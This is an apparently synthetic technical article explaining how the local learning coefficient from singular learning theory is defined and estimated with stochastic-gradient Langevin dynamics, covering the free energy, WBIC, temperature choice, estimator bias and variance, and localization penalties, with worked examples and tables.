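# Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient with Stochastic-Gradient Langevin Dynamics

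## What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that describes the shape of a model's loss around one setting of its parameters, usually the weights of a trained neural network. It measures how fast the volume of nearby parameters with loss within a given tolerance of the original shrinks as the tolerance is reduced. A smaller coefficient means that more of the nearby settings do almost as well as the trained one. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which different parameters can make identical predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined the local version and proposed estimating it with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which samples parameters near the trained weights by taking minibatch gradient steps and adding random noise to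 each.

### Loss, prior and posterior

Take a model p(y | x, w) that assigns a probability to an output y given an input x, with d real parameters collected in w. On n training pairs (x_i, y_i) its training loss is the average negative log-likelihood:

L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w)

This is small when the model gives high probability to the observed outputs. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, has this form. So does squared error, up to constants, if the model predicts a number with Gaussian noise around it. The population loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(y | x, w) over fresh data from the same source. Nobody knows the distribution behind a real dataset, so L can't be computed. All the computing therefore uses L_n, although the geometry concerns L.

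A prior φ(w) is a probability density over the parameters, fixed before seeing the data. The posterior reweights it by how well each parameter fits the data. The likelihood of the n training outputs is exp(−n L_n(w)), so the posterior density is proportional to φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)). The factor n makes the posterior very sensitive to differences in loss. With 10,000 samples, increasing the average loss by only 0.01 divides the likelihood by e^100. A tempered posterior uses an inverse temperature β to weaken or strengthen this sensitivity, and has density proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβ L_n(w)).

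### The volume law

Let w* be a local minimum of L, and draw a small ball around it in which no parameter has lower loss. For a tolerance δ > 0, let V(δ) be the volume of the parameters w in the ball with L(w) − L(w*) < δ. As δ goes to zero this volume follows the law

V(δ) ≈ c δ^λ (−log δ)^(m−1)

where c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is an integer between 1 and d. The exponent λ, written λ(w*) when the point matters, is the local learning coefficient; algebraic geometers know it as the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). The integer m is the multiplicity. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out and the law is a plain power of δ. Lau and colleagues also give λ a reading in bits. Singling out the low-loss set within the ball takes −log₂ of the fraction of the ball that it fills, and halving an already small tolerance adds about λ bits to that cost.

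The easiest case is a quadratic bowl, where the loss near w* rises as ½(κ₁w₁² + … + κ_d w_d²). The curvatures κ_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and are all positive. The low-loss set is then an ellipsoid with half-axes √(2δ/κ_i), and its volume is proportional to δ^(d/2) divided by the square root of the product of the curvatures. So λ = d/2, with each parameter contributing one half, and m = 1. The curvatures affect only the constant c, so steep and shallow bowls have the same coefficient. For example, in two dimensions the loss w₁² + w₂² gives a disc of radius √δ and area πδ, so λ = 1.

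The loss w₁²w₂⁴ arises, up to a constant factor, when a model predicts y as w₁w₂²x plus Gaussian noise and the truth is noise alone. It is zero along both coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Inside the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1 (a disc would change only the constant), the loss is below δ where |w₁| < √δ / w₂². Every w₁ in the square qualifies when |w₂| is below δ^(1/4), and beyond that the range of w₁ narrows as |w₂| grows. Integrating over w₂ gives an area of 8δ^(1/4) − 4δ^(1/2). The first term dominates for small δ, so λ = 1/4.

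Changing the exponent from 1 to 1/4 has a large effect on the area. At δ = 0.0001, the bowl w₁² + w₂² leaves an area of about 0.0003, while w₁²w₂⁴ leaves 0.76, nearly a fifth of the square. Reducing δ by a further factor of 10,000 shrinks the first area by the same factor, but the second by only a little less than ten.

Unlike the previous two examples, the loss w₁²w₂² has a logarithm in its volume. Levine (2026) uses it in *Math for AI safety*, an introduction for mathematicians. The zero set is the same pair of crossing axes, but now both factors vanish at the same rate. The low-loss area in the square is 2√δ log(1/δ) + 4√δ, so λ = 1/2, and the multiplicity is m = 2 because the two factors are tied.

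### Why curvature is not enough

A minimum is degenerate when the loss has zero curvature there in at least one direction. Neural networks have such minima for structural reasons. For instance, if all the weights leading out of a hidden unit are zero, the weights leading into it can change freely without changing the output. Neither counting the flat directions nor computing the volume from the Hessian handles degeneracy in general, as functions of two variables show.

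| Loss near the origin | Hessian at the origin | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | two positive curvatures | 1 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | zero matrix | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | zero matrix | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | zero matrix | 1/4 | 1 |

The last three losses have the same Hessian at the origin, so any quantity that depends only on the Hessian, such as its rank, trace, determinant or number of flat directions (two here), is the same for all three. But their volumes shrink at different rates. The ellipsoid formula predicts an infinite volume for each because it divides by the square root of the determinant, which is zero. Adding a small constant to the zero eigenvalues makes the prediction finite, but it then depends on the constant, and the power of δ is still d/2, which is wrong for all three.

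The dimension of the set where the loss is zero does not determine the local learning coefficient. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, this set consists of two lines, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0, each of dimension one. Away from the origin, the loss behaves like a multiple of w₁² near the first line, so the coefficient there is 1/2. Near the second line it behaves like a multiple of w₂⁴, so the coefficient is 1/4.

How much the Hessian does determine follows from a splitting lemma that Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove for losses that behave, up to constant factors, like a sum of squares of analytic functions. If s directions have positive curvature at w*, then suitable coordinates separate them from the rest, and

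λ = s/2 + λ_res

where λ_res is the coefficient of a residual loss in the remaining d − s coordinates, a loss with no quadratic part. For w₀² + w₁²w₂⁴, say, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If the residual loss is identically zero, λ_res is zero too and counting curved directions gives the right answer. This is the benign sort of degeneracy, in which the flat directions are exactly flat. Otherwise s/2 is only a lower bound. The upper bound is d/2, and in a network with far more parameters than curved directions the gap between the two bounds can be enormous.

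### The same exponent in the free energy

The volume V(δ) is hard to measure directly. With λ = 100, a modest value for a network, tightening the tolerance a hundredfold shrinks the volume by a factor of about 10^200, and no amount of throwing random points into the ball will find what is left. The route to an estimate runs through a second quantity, the local free energy:

F_n = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)) dw

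with the integral taken over the ball around w*. The integral is large when the ball holds a lot of prior probability on parameters that fit the data well, so a low free energy means that the posterior favours this neighbourhood. For large n,

F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

The coefficient of log n is the same λ as in the volume law. To see why, take the factor exp(−n L_n(w*)) out of the integral; it supplies the first term. What remains under the integral is exp(−n × excess loss). This is close to 1 wherever the excess loss is well below 1/n, and practically zero wherever the excess is many times 1/n. So the integral is roughly the volume of parameters with excess loss below 1/n, which is V(1/n). Putting δ = 1/n into the volume law gives c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n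 plus a constant. The sample size, in other words, sets the tolerance. (This sketch treats L_n as if it were L. Controlling the random difference between them is the hard part of the proof.)

For the quadratic bowl, the posterior concentrates in a ball of radius about n^(−1/2), as Levine explains, and the prior volume of that ball is of order n^(−d/2). The penalty is therefore (d/2) log n, the same as the parameter penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing statistical models. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which corresponds to the Hessian here, is positive definite everywhere. All other models are singular. The BIC approximation to the free energy holds for regular models but fails for singular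 ones, where λ replaces d/2.

If two neighbourhoods have equal training loss, but one has λ = 1 and the other has λ = 1/4, their free energies at n = 10,000 differ by ¾ log n, or about 6.9. The more degenerate neighbourhood, with λ = 1/4, therefore holds roughly a thousand times as much posterior probability, ignoring constants.

The expansion holds under conditions that Lau and colleagues list. The prior must be positive at w*. No other minimum in the ball with the same loss may be more degenerate than w*, because the smallest exponent in the ball dominates the integral. For example, with the loss w₁²w₂⁴, a small ball centred on w₁ = 0, w₂ = ½ gives the correct local value of 1/2, but the exponent drops to 1/4 if the ball is large enough to reach the line w₂ = 0. The expansion also requires relatively finite variance, which means that, near the optimal parameters, the mean squared log-likelihood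 ratio between the best parameter and a neighbour is at most a constant times the mean log-likelihood ratio. This holds automatically if the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data, and their caution seems right because nobody knows the true distribution of natural images or text.

### Coordinates, and the trouble with exact values

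The coefficient does not change under a smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse. Such a change scales small volumes by the absolute value of its Jacobian determinant, which lies between two positive constants near w*. The new V(δ) therefore lies between two constant multiples of the old one, and constant multiples do not affect the exponent or the power of the logarithm. The volume at any fixed δ does change, and so do the curvatures. For example, multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten changes the Hessian but leaves every prediction the same. A complexity measure that changes under this rescaling depends partly on an arbitrary choice of weights.

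The inverse must be smooth for λ to be preserved. Substituting w = u³ in the loss w² gives u⁶, and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6, because the inverse map, the cube root, is not smooth at zero. So λ depends on both the function and how a particular model parameterises it. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model that predicts w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 at w = 1, where the model implements the simple function, and 1/16 at w = 0, where it implements the lookup table. By this measure, the lookup table is the less complex of the two for that model to implement.

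Exact values of λ come from a resolution of singularities. This is a change of coordinates w = g(u), of a more drastic kind than the ones above because it may collapse a whole line or surface to a point. After it, on each of several coordinate patches, the excess loss is a single product u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the Jacobian is a product u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d) times a positive smooth function. Then

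λ = the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j)

over all coordinates and patches around w*, and m is the largest number of coordinates that reach this value in one patch. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is already a product, with every h equal to zero, so the candidates are 1/2 and 1/4 and the answer is 1/4. For w₁²w₂² both candidates are 1/2, hence m = 2. The bowl w₁² + w₂² is not a product, but setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²) with Jacobian |u|, and (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as before.

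Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists for any real analytic loss, but Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, describe computing one as generally impractical. They present what they believe is the first deterministic algorithm that handles every polynomial in two variables, but networks have far more than two parameters. Mathematicians have also worked out particular families by hand, including some mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks, whose known values are later used to test the estimator. Exact values are hard to obtain even for networks with a single hidden layer. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, obtains upper bounds for a broad class of activation functions and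 shows that they can lie strictly above the true value. No exact method is in sight for a trained transformer or image classifier, so the coefficient has to be estimated by sampling.

### Sampling in place of integration

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of methods for computing averages under a probability distribution that is too complicated to draw from directly. In the classic version, a program starts at some point, proposes a small random move, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that compares the densities at the new and old points. The rule uses only the ratio of the two densities, so the program never needs the normalizing constant, which for a posterior would be an integral over all the weights. If the current point already follows the target distribution, the next point does too, and under mild conditions a long enough run visits each region in proportion to its probability.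 One such run is a chain, and each recorded state is a draw. The user discards the early draws, called burn-in, because they still reflect the starting point. The average of any function over the remaining draws then approximates its average under the distribution. However, successive draws resemble each other, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent ones, and a chain can stay in one region for a long time without any obvious sign that it has missed the others. Langevin methods replace the random proposal with a step along the gradient of the log density plus Gaussian noise, which suits neural networks because their gradients are efficient to compute.

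The free energy is minus the logarithm of a normalizing constant, which cancels out of the ratio. A chain can only estimate averages, so it can't estimate the free energy directly. But Watanabe proved that the average total loss under a tempered posterior, at β = 1/log n, has the same leading terms as the free energy, and a chain can estimate that average.

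## Turning the coefficient into an average loss

The estimator that Lau and colleagues proposed for the local learning coefficient is

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

where E averages over the tempered posterior near w*. To compute it, one draws parameters from that posterior, finds how far their loss lies above the loss at w* on average, and multiplies by nβ, the total weight of the loss in the posterior's exponent. If the loss barely rises under such draws, the estimate is small.

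### From the volume law to the mean

The derivation is simplest with the population loss L in place of L_n. Write K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) for the excess loss and t for the product nβ, and let

Z(t) = ∫ exp(−t K(w)) φ(w) dw

with the integral taken over the ball around w*. Differentiating with respect to t brings a factor −K down under the integral, so the average excess loss is

E[K] = −d(log Z)/dt

and all that remains is to find how fast Z decays. Slice the ball into thin shells of equal excess loss. The shell between δ and δ + dδ has volume V′(δ) dδ, and every parameter in it receives the weight exp(−tδ). The prior is nearly constant close to w*, so Z(t) is proportional to the integral of exp(−tδ) V′(δ) over δ. Substituting δ = s/t and using the volume law V(δ) ≈ c δ^λ (−log δ)^(m−1) gives, for large t,

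Z(t) ≈ C t^(−λ) (log t)^(m−1)

where C collects c, the prior density and a gamma function of λ. Taking the logarithm, differentiating and multiplying by −t leaves

t E[K] ≈ λ − (m − 1)/log t.

The constant C has dropped out, and with it the curvatures and the height of the prior. We can therefore get the exponent of the volume law from the average loss without knowing C.

When m = 1, the derivation also shows that for large t, tK follows a gamma distribution with shape λ, whose mean and variance are both λ. With λ = 100, a single draw gives about 100 ± 10, and the average of a hundred independent draws is typically within about 1 of λ. Running a chain for longer reduces this part of the error, even though its draws are correlated.

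When the exponent contains the population loss, the distribution depends on n and β only through their product. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls such a distribution an annealed posterior and proves that the corresponding estimator converges in probability to λ when the number of draws goes to infinity first and then n does.

### Cases with a known answer

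If K = w^(2k) and w ranges over the whole real line, substituting w = t^(−1/(2k)) s gives Z(t) as a constant times t^(−1/(2k)). So t E[K] is exactly 1/(2k) at every t. Restricting w to an interval around zero changes t E[K] by an amount exponentially small in t.

For the quadratic bowl K(w) = ½(κ₁w₁² + … + κ_d w_d²) with a flat prior, the tempered posterior is Gaussian with variance 1/(tκ_i) in direction i. Each term of the loss averages 1/(2t) regardless of κ_i, so t E[K] is exactly d/2.

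The loss u²v², with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, behaves worse. Integrating over the square between −1 and 1 gives Z(t) = √(π/t) (log t + 1.96), apart from an exponentially small term, and therefore

t E[K] = 1/2 − 1/(log t + 1.96).

With a million samples and β = 1/log n, the product nβ is about 72,000. The leading-order shift, 1/log t, is then 0.09, which would put the answer at 0.41. Including the constant 1.96 reduces the shift to 0.076. Reducing it to 0.01 would require t of about 10^43, so no realistic dataset eliminates the shift. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) gives a target of 0.4246 for the same loss with a Gaussian penalty around the origin, using a related estimator based on the variance of the loss.

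The same integration over the square gives the following values of t E[K].

| Loss | λ | m | t = 1,000 | t = 72,000 | t = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0.5 | 2 | 0.387 | 0.424 | 0.456 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0.25 | 1 | 0.226 | 0.242 | 0.249 |

The last row has no logarithm in its leading term. It still starts low because the line w₁ = 0, which has the larger exponent 1/2, adds a correction to the volume. That correction shrinks like t^(−1/4), far faster than a logarithmic correction would.

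Nobody knows the multiplicity m of a trained network, so a user can't add back the missing term (m − 1)/log t. The omission hardly matters when the coefficient is in the hundreds and m is small. If m were comparable with log t, the leading-order formula would be unreliable.

### Why the temperature has to be high

The estimator has to use L_n instead of L, so it works with the excess loss on the training sample, which is K(w) plus noise. Relatively finite variance, one of the conditions behind the free-energy expansion, bounds the standard deviation of this noise by a constant times √(K/n). Multiplying by n gives a signal of nK and noise at most of order √(nK).

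A typical draw from the tempered posterior has nK near λ/β. At β = 1, the signal is about λ and the noise about √λ. More data does not change their ratio, because the posterior concentrates around w* as fast as the noise falls. Lowering β moves typical draws to higher loss, where the noise is smaller relative to the signal. Multiplying by β then gives a signal of λ with noise of about √(λβ).

So β should go to zero as n grows, to suppress the noise, but slowly enough that nβ still goes to infinity. Otherwise the draws would not approach w* and the volume law would not apply. The choice β = 1/log n meets both requirements, and its particular form comes from the free energy.

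### One temperature in place of many

Define the tempered free energy as F_n(β) = −log ∫ φ(w) exp(−nβ L_n(w)) dw. It is zero at β = 0, since the prior integrates to one, and at β = 1 it is the ordinary free energy F_n. Its derivative is the average total loss E_β[nL_n], where the subscript gives the temperature of the posterior. Hence

F_n = ∫₀¹ E_β[nL_n(w)] dβ.

Statisticians call the numerical use of this identity thermodynamic integration. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) describes the method as choosing a schedule of temperatures from 0 to 1, running a chain at each, and integrating the averages with the trapezoidal rule. The part of the average that depends on λ is roughly λ/β once β is well above 1/n, so each tenfold increase in β adds the same 2.3λ to the integral. With a million samples, the schedule has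 to cover six such increases, which takes considerable computation.

Watanabe showed that one temperature is enough in principle. The derivative of E_β[nL_n] with respect to β is minus the variance of the total loss, so the average falls as β rises. By the mean value theorem, there is then exactly one β* between 0 and 1 at which the average equals the integral. To leading order, the average is nL_n(w*) + λ/β and the free energy is nL_n(w*) + λ log n, so they agree when β = 1/log n. The unknown λ cancels, so the same temperature works for every model and data distribution. The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) is the average total loss at this temperature. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) expresses it as the slope of the tempered free energy at the same temperature.

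The theorem itself covers any β = β₀/log n with β₀ a positive constant, and gives

E_β[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(w*) + λ/β + U_n √(λ/(2β)) + a remainder that stays bounded in probability

where U_n is a random variable with mean zero that depends on the training sample and becomes Gaussian for large n. Subtracting nL_n(w*) and multiplying by β turns the left side into λ̂ and the right side into λ plus errors. Lau and colleagues also write down an idealized estimator that divides the free energy itself, less nL_n(w*), by log n. Even if someone could compute it, the log log n term in the free energy would lower it by (m − 1) log log n / log n, which is 0.19 for m = 2 and a million samples. That is about twice the leading-order shift in the average loss.

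WBIC agrees only roughly with the free energy at moderate n. Friel and colleagues tested it on simulated data from a normal distribution with unknown mean, where β* can be solved for exactly, using 100 datasets at each of four sizes from 50 to 10,000. β* approached 1/log n as the samples grew, but typically differed from it by a large amount at the small sizes. Widening the prior made WBIC less accurate. The free energy in this model contains half the logarithm of the prior variance, so multiplying that variance by a hundred adds 2.3 to the free energy but hardly changes WBIC. When they assumed β* was known, however, sampling at that single temperature gave lower Monte Carlo variance than an ideally tuned integral over temperatures, by orders of magnitude at large n.

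Much of this discrepancy is harmless for estimating λ, because the λ/β term is present whether β₀ is ½, 1 or 2. The value 1/log n matters more for approximating the free energy than for measuring the coefficient, and practitioners also use other temperatures.

An approximation of the posterior that takes less computation could not replace sampling. Variational methods, for example, fit a simpler distribution, such as one with independent parameters. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* points out that in singular models the log n coefficient of their free energy differs from λ.

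### How far the exact average strays from λ

Suppose a perfect sampler returns E[L_n(w)] without any error. At β = 1/log n the estimate still fluctuates from one training sample to another, by

U_n √(λ/(2 log n)).

Watanabe proved that if the model can reproduce the true distribution, the variance of U_n is below 1. The square root is then an upper limit on the standard deviation.

| λ | n = 10⁴ | n = 10⁶ | n = 10¹² | share of λ at n = 10⁶ |
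|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 6% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 23 | 19 | 13 | 0.19% |

Squaring the sample size from 10^6 to 10^12 reduces the fluctuation by only 29%, and halving the fluctuation would take 10^24 samples. Running a longer chain doesn't help either, because U_n is determined by the dataset. Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, derive the same 1/√(log n) rate for three estimators with different formulas, so the slow rate is not unique to this one.

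Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, shows for a variance-based estimator that averaging over several independent datasets divides the variance by their number, while enlarging a single dataset reduces it only in proportion to 1/log n. If the same holds for the mean-loss estimator, as the independence of the samples implies, splitting a million samples into a hundred parts and averaging the estimates would reduce the scale for λ = 1 from 0.19 to 0.023. But each part would have only 10,000 samples, so the biases that depend on n would be larger.

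In some models U_n vanishes. One example is a model with a single parameter w that predicts y as wx plus unit Gaussian noise, where x has mean square one and the true y is noise alone. If the noise in the sample happens to correlate with x, the correlation lowers the training loss on one side of w = 0 and raises it by the same amount on the other. To this order, the two effects cancel in the average.

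If the model instead predicts w²x, the excess loss is ½w⁴ and λ = 1/4. The correlation now shifts the training loss in the same direction on both sides of zero, down if it is positive and up if it is negative, so its effects don't cancel. The theorem's formula for U_n gives an estimate of about 1/4 − 0.24 g√β, where g is a standard normal variable that measures the correlation. With a million samples, the estimate's standard deviation is 0.064, about a quarter of the coefficient. Watanabe calls the first kind of model odd and the second even, after the powers in the resolved coordinates, and proves that U_n is zero in every odd model, which includes all regular models.

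The bounded remainder can be large in a large model. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, identified its average as −ν, where ν is the singular fluctuation. In the limit of large n, ν is β/2 times the expected sum, over the training samples, of the posterior variance of each sample's log-likelihood. Since ν is always positive, the estimate measured from w* is low by ν/log n on average. For a normal distribution with unknown mean, λ and ν are both 1/2. A regular model made of 200 such means therefore has λ = 100 and an average estimate of 100(1 − β), or about 93 with a million samples. This shift of 7 is far larger than the 1.9 in the table.

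Imai tested the correction on two regression models for 42 radiata pine specimens, where the exact free energies are 310.13 and 301.70. WBIC gave 308.09 and 299.33. Adding an estimate of ν raised these to 310.10 and 300.83, closing nearly all of the gap for the first model and a little under two-thirds of it for the second.

### When w* was fitted to the same data

In the theorem, w* is a minimum of the population loss. In practice, the user has weights ŵ that were trained to make L_n small, and the estimator measures the rise in L_n from ŵ. L_n(ŵ) is lower than L_n(w*) because training has fitted some of the noise. Using L_n(ŵ) as the baseline instead of L_n(w*) therefore raises the estimate by nβ (L_n(w*) − L_n(ŵ)).

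This helps in a regular model. Fitting d parameters lowers the total training loss by d/2 on average, and ν is also d/2, so the two biases offset each other. With an exactly quadratic loss and a flat prior, the estimate measured from ŵ is d/2 in every sample. For the 200 means above, the estimate would be 100 instead of 93.

That cancellation does not hold in general. Watanabe warns that in singular models the drop in total loss is much larger than d/2, because a set of parameters fits the truth equally well and training can reach whichever one best matches the noise. He concludes that in these models WBIC's baseline should not be replaced by the fitted one. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the data are used twice but report no adverse effect in deep linear networks, where estimates from trained weights matched the known coefficients about as well as estimates from a population minimum.

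A network that memorises noisy labels is a harder case. If memorising lowers the average training loss by 0.001, the estimate rises by 72 with a million samples and β = 1/log n. The theory assumes the drop in total loss stays bounded as n grows, but here it is 1,000.

### The conditions, and what networks do to them

The theorem requires conditions other than a large sample, several of which the free-energy expansion also requires. Near a single w*, the theorem's main conditions compare with what holds for a trained network as follows.

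| Condition | Trained network |
|---|---|
| The parameters range over a compact set, with w* inside it and a positive prior there | Holds for a small closed ball |
| The log-likelihood ratio is an analytic function of the parameters | Holds for tanh units; generally fails for ReLU units, which have a kink |
| The samples are independent draws from one distribution | Plausible for separate images, false for neighbouring words of a text |
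| w* is a local minimum of the population loss | Unknown; training works on L_n and may stop early |
| No equally good minimum in the ball is more degenerate than w* | Unknown |
| All the best parameters in the ball give the same distribution | Unknown |
| Relatively finite variance | Holds if the model is regular or can reproduce the truth; otherwise fails in general |

The entry on relatively finite variance is the most troubling. Watanabe states that a singular model that cannot reproduce the true distribution does not satisfy this condition in general. A network trained on photographs or text is singular and almost certainly cannot reproduce the true distribution exactly. Without the condition, the noise in the training loss need not shrink along with the excess loss, and the argument for the √(λβ) error no longer holds. Experiments in which another network of the same kind generates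 the labels avoid this problem, but their results are already the easiest to trust.

These conditions are sufficient, though, and Lau and colleagues note that many of the theory's results still hold when some of them are relaxed. If a condition is violated, the estimate is no longer guaranteed, but it may still be correct.

Compactness matters in practice. For u²v² with a flat prior over the whole plane, Z(t) is infinite at every t because the low-loss regions along the two axes extend forever. The tempered posterior therefore does not exist, and a chain would wander out along the axes without settling. Lau and colleagues keep the samples near w* with a Gaussian penalty instead of confining them to a ball. They derive an expansion of the same form for the penalized average, but with its own exponent in place of λ(w*). They conjecture, but have not proved, that the two are equal for suitable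 penalties.

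## Keeping the samples near the trained parameter

The theory behind the estimator restricts every average to a small ball around w*. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that this requires choosing a radius. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* removes the dependence on radius in theory by obtaining λ(w*) as the limit of the coefficients of shrinking balls. But a sampler has to use a finite size, and in practice it uses a soft penalty instead of a ball.

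### Why a hard wall is awkward

Confining the samples to a ball means setting the density to zero outside it. Inside the ball, the gradient of the log density comes from the loss alone, so it doesn't indicate where the boundary is, and at the boundary the gradient does not exist. The program would therefore have to check every step and reject, reflect or pull back any that land outside.

With two parameters, the chain leaving the ball would be a nuisance, but with a million it would leave at nearly every step. At step size ε, the noise in one Langevin step has variance ε in each of the d coordinates, so its typical length is √(εd). In *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, the first version of the paper that introduced the estimator, Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) sampled around an image classifier with 1,863,690 weights at ε = 10⁻⁵. The noise in a single step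 then has length 4.3, so the chain would immediately leave a ball of radius 1. Reducing that length to 0.01 would need a step size nearly 200,000 times smaller, and the chain would need that many times more steps to move as far.

Pulling stray samples back to the surface of the ball piles them up there, so it doesn't solve the problem. Even a perfect sampler would draw most of its samples near the surface if most directions were flat, because in a thousand dimensions 99.996% of a ball's volume lies within 1% of the radius from its surface. The estimate would then depend heavily on the radius.

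Lau and colleagues instead multiply the tempered posterior by a factor that decays smoothly with distance from w*, so that the sampler draws from a density proportional to

exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

where γ > 0 is the localization strength. The factor acts as a Gaussian prior centred at w*, with variance 1/γ in every parameter. It replaces the model's own prior, which they leave out because a prior that is positive at w* changes only the bounded terms of the free energy. The gradient gains one extra term, a pull of γ(w* − w) towards the centre, which takes almost no time to compute. The penalty affects only where the draws fall. The average in the formula for λ̂ is still the average of the plain training loss, although its value now depends on γ, which the notation λ̂(w*) hides.

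### A soft count of curved directions

A quadratic loss shows exactly what the penalty does. Suppose that L_n(w) − L_n(w*) = ½ Σ κ_i w_i², with w* at the origin and every κ_i at least zero. The exponent of the penalized density is then

−½ Σ (nβκ_i + γ) w_i²

so each w_i is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/(nβκ_i + γ). The average excess loss in direction i is half of κ_i times this variance. Multiplying by nβ and summing gives

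λ̂ = ½ Σ nβκ_i / (nβκ_i + γ).

Without the penalty, every curved direction contributes one half. With the penalty, a direction contributes nearly one half if κ_i is far above γ/(nβ), one quarter if κ_i equals γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if κ_i is far below it. An exactly flat direction contributes zero, the correct value, at every γ.

*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives this sum, without the factor of one half, as the effective dimension of a Gaussian linear model, following work by MacKay in 1992, and describes it as the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. Each fraction is one minus the ratio of w_i's variance under the full density to its variance under the penalty alone, which is 1/γ. A direction therefore adds more to the sum the further the loss reduces the samples' variance along it below 1/γ.

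With a million samples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, so the threshold γ/(nβ) is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ at γ = 1 and 1.4 × 10⁻³ at γ = 100. Five directions with curvatures between 1 and 10⁻⁷ contribute as follows.

| Curvature κ | Contribution at γ = 1 | Contribution at γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| 10⁻² | 0.499 | 0.439 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.493 | 0.210 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.210 | 0.004 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
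| Total | 1.71 | 1.15 |

The local learning coefficient of this loss is 2.5, since all five curvatures are positive. Neither estimate is close, and more sampling would not help because the table contains exact averages. More data would help, but slowly. To bring the contribution of the direction with κ = 10⁻⁵ within 5% of one half at γ = 1, nβ would have to reach 1.9 million, which requires about 33 million data points.

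A direction with curvature 10⁻⁷ is flat for most purposes, so an estimate that ignores it may describe the network better than the exact exponent, 2.5. The soft count is then meaningful in its own right, but it depends on the resolution set by γ/(nβ), and two estimates are comparable only if they share that ratio. Lau, Murfet and Wei tried γ values of 10, 100 and 1,000 for their image classifier and found that too strong a penalty lowered the estimate, much as too short a chain does. The formula predicts this decrease for any loss that is close to quadratic.

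### Directions with no curvature

In the quadratic case the estimate contains nothing that one couldn't compute from the Hessian. The loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4 and zero curvature at the origin, so the soft count gives 0 for it at every γ. The sampled average does better. Under the density exp(−nβw⁴ − γw²/2), substituting w = (nβ)^(−1/4) s turns the exponent into

−s⁴ − ½ (γ/√(nβ)) s²

and λ̂ becomes the average of s⁴. It therefore depends on γ and nβ only through the ratio γ/√(nβ). If the ratio is small, the penalty drops out and the average is 1/4. If it is large, w is nearly Gaussian with variance 1/γ, the average of w⁴ is 3/γ², and the estimate falls off as 3nβ/γ². The crossover lies around γ = √(nβ), or 269 for a million samples.

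For the loss w^(2k), the same substitution gives a crossover at γ = (nβ)^(1/k). With n = 10⁶ and β = 1/log n, the crossover falls to 16 for w⁸, whose learning coefficient is 1/8. Numerical integration at these values of n and β gives the following estimates.

| γ | Loss w⁴ (λ = 0.25) | Loss w⁸ (λ = 0.125) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.123 |
| 10 | 0.247 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 0.221 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.000008 |
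| 10,000 | 0.002 | below 10⁻⁹ |

So a penalty of 100 is tolerable for w⁴ and ruinous for w⁸. Flatter minima let the samples spread further before the loss pushes back, which gives the penalty more to act on. Integration by parts makes the shortfall exact. For w⁴ it gives

λ̂ = ¼ (1 − γ E[w²])

and for w^(2k) the same formula holds with 1/(2k) in place of ¼. The estimate is right only if the samples spread much less than they would under the penalty alone.

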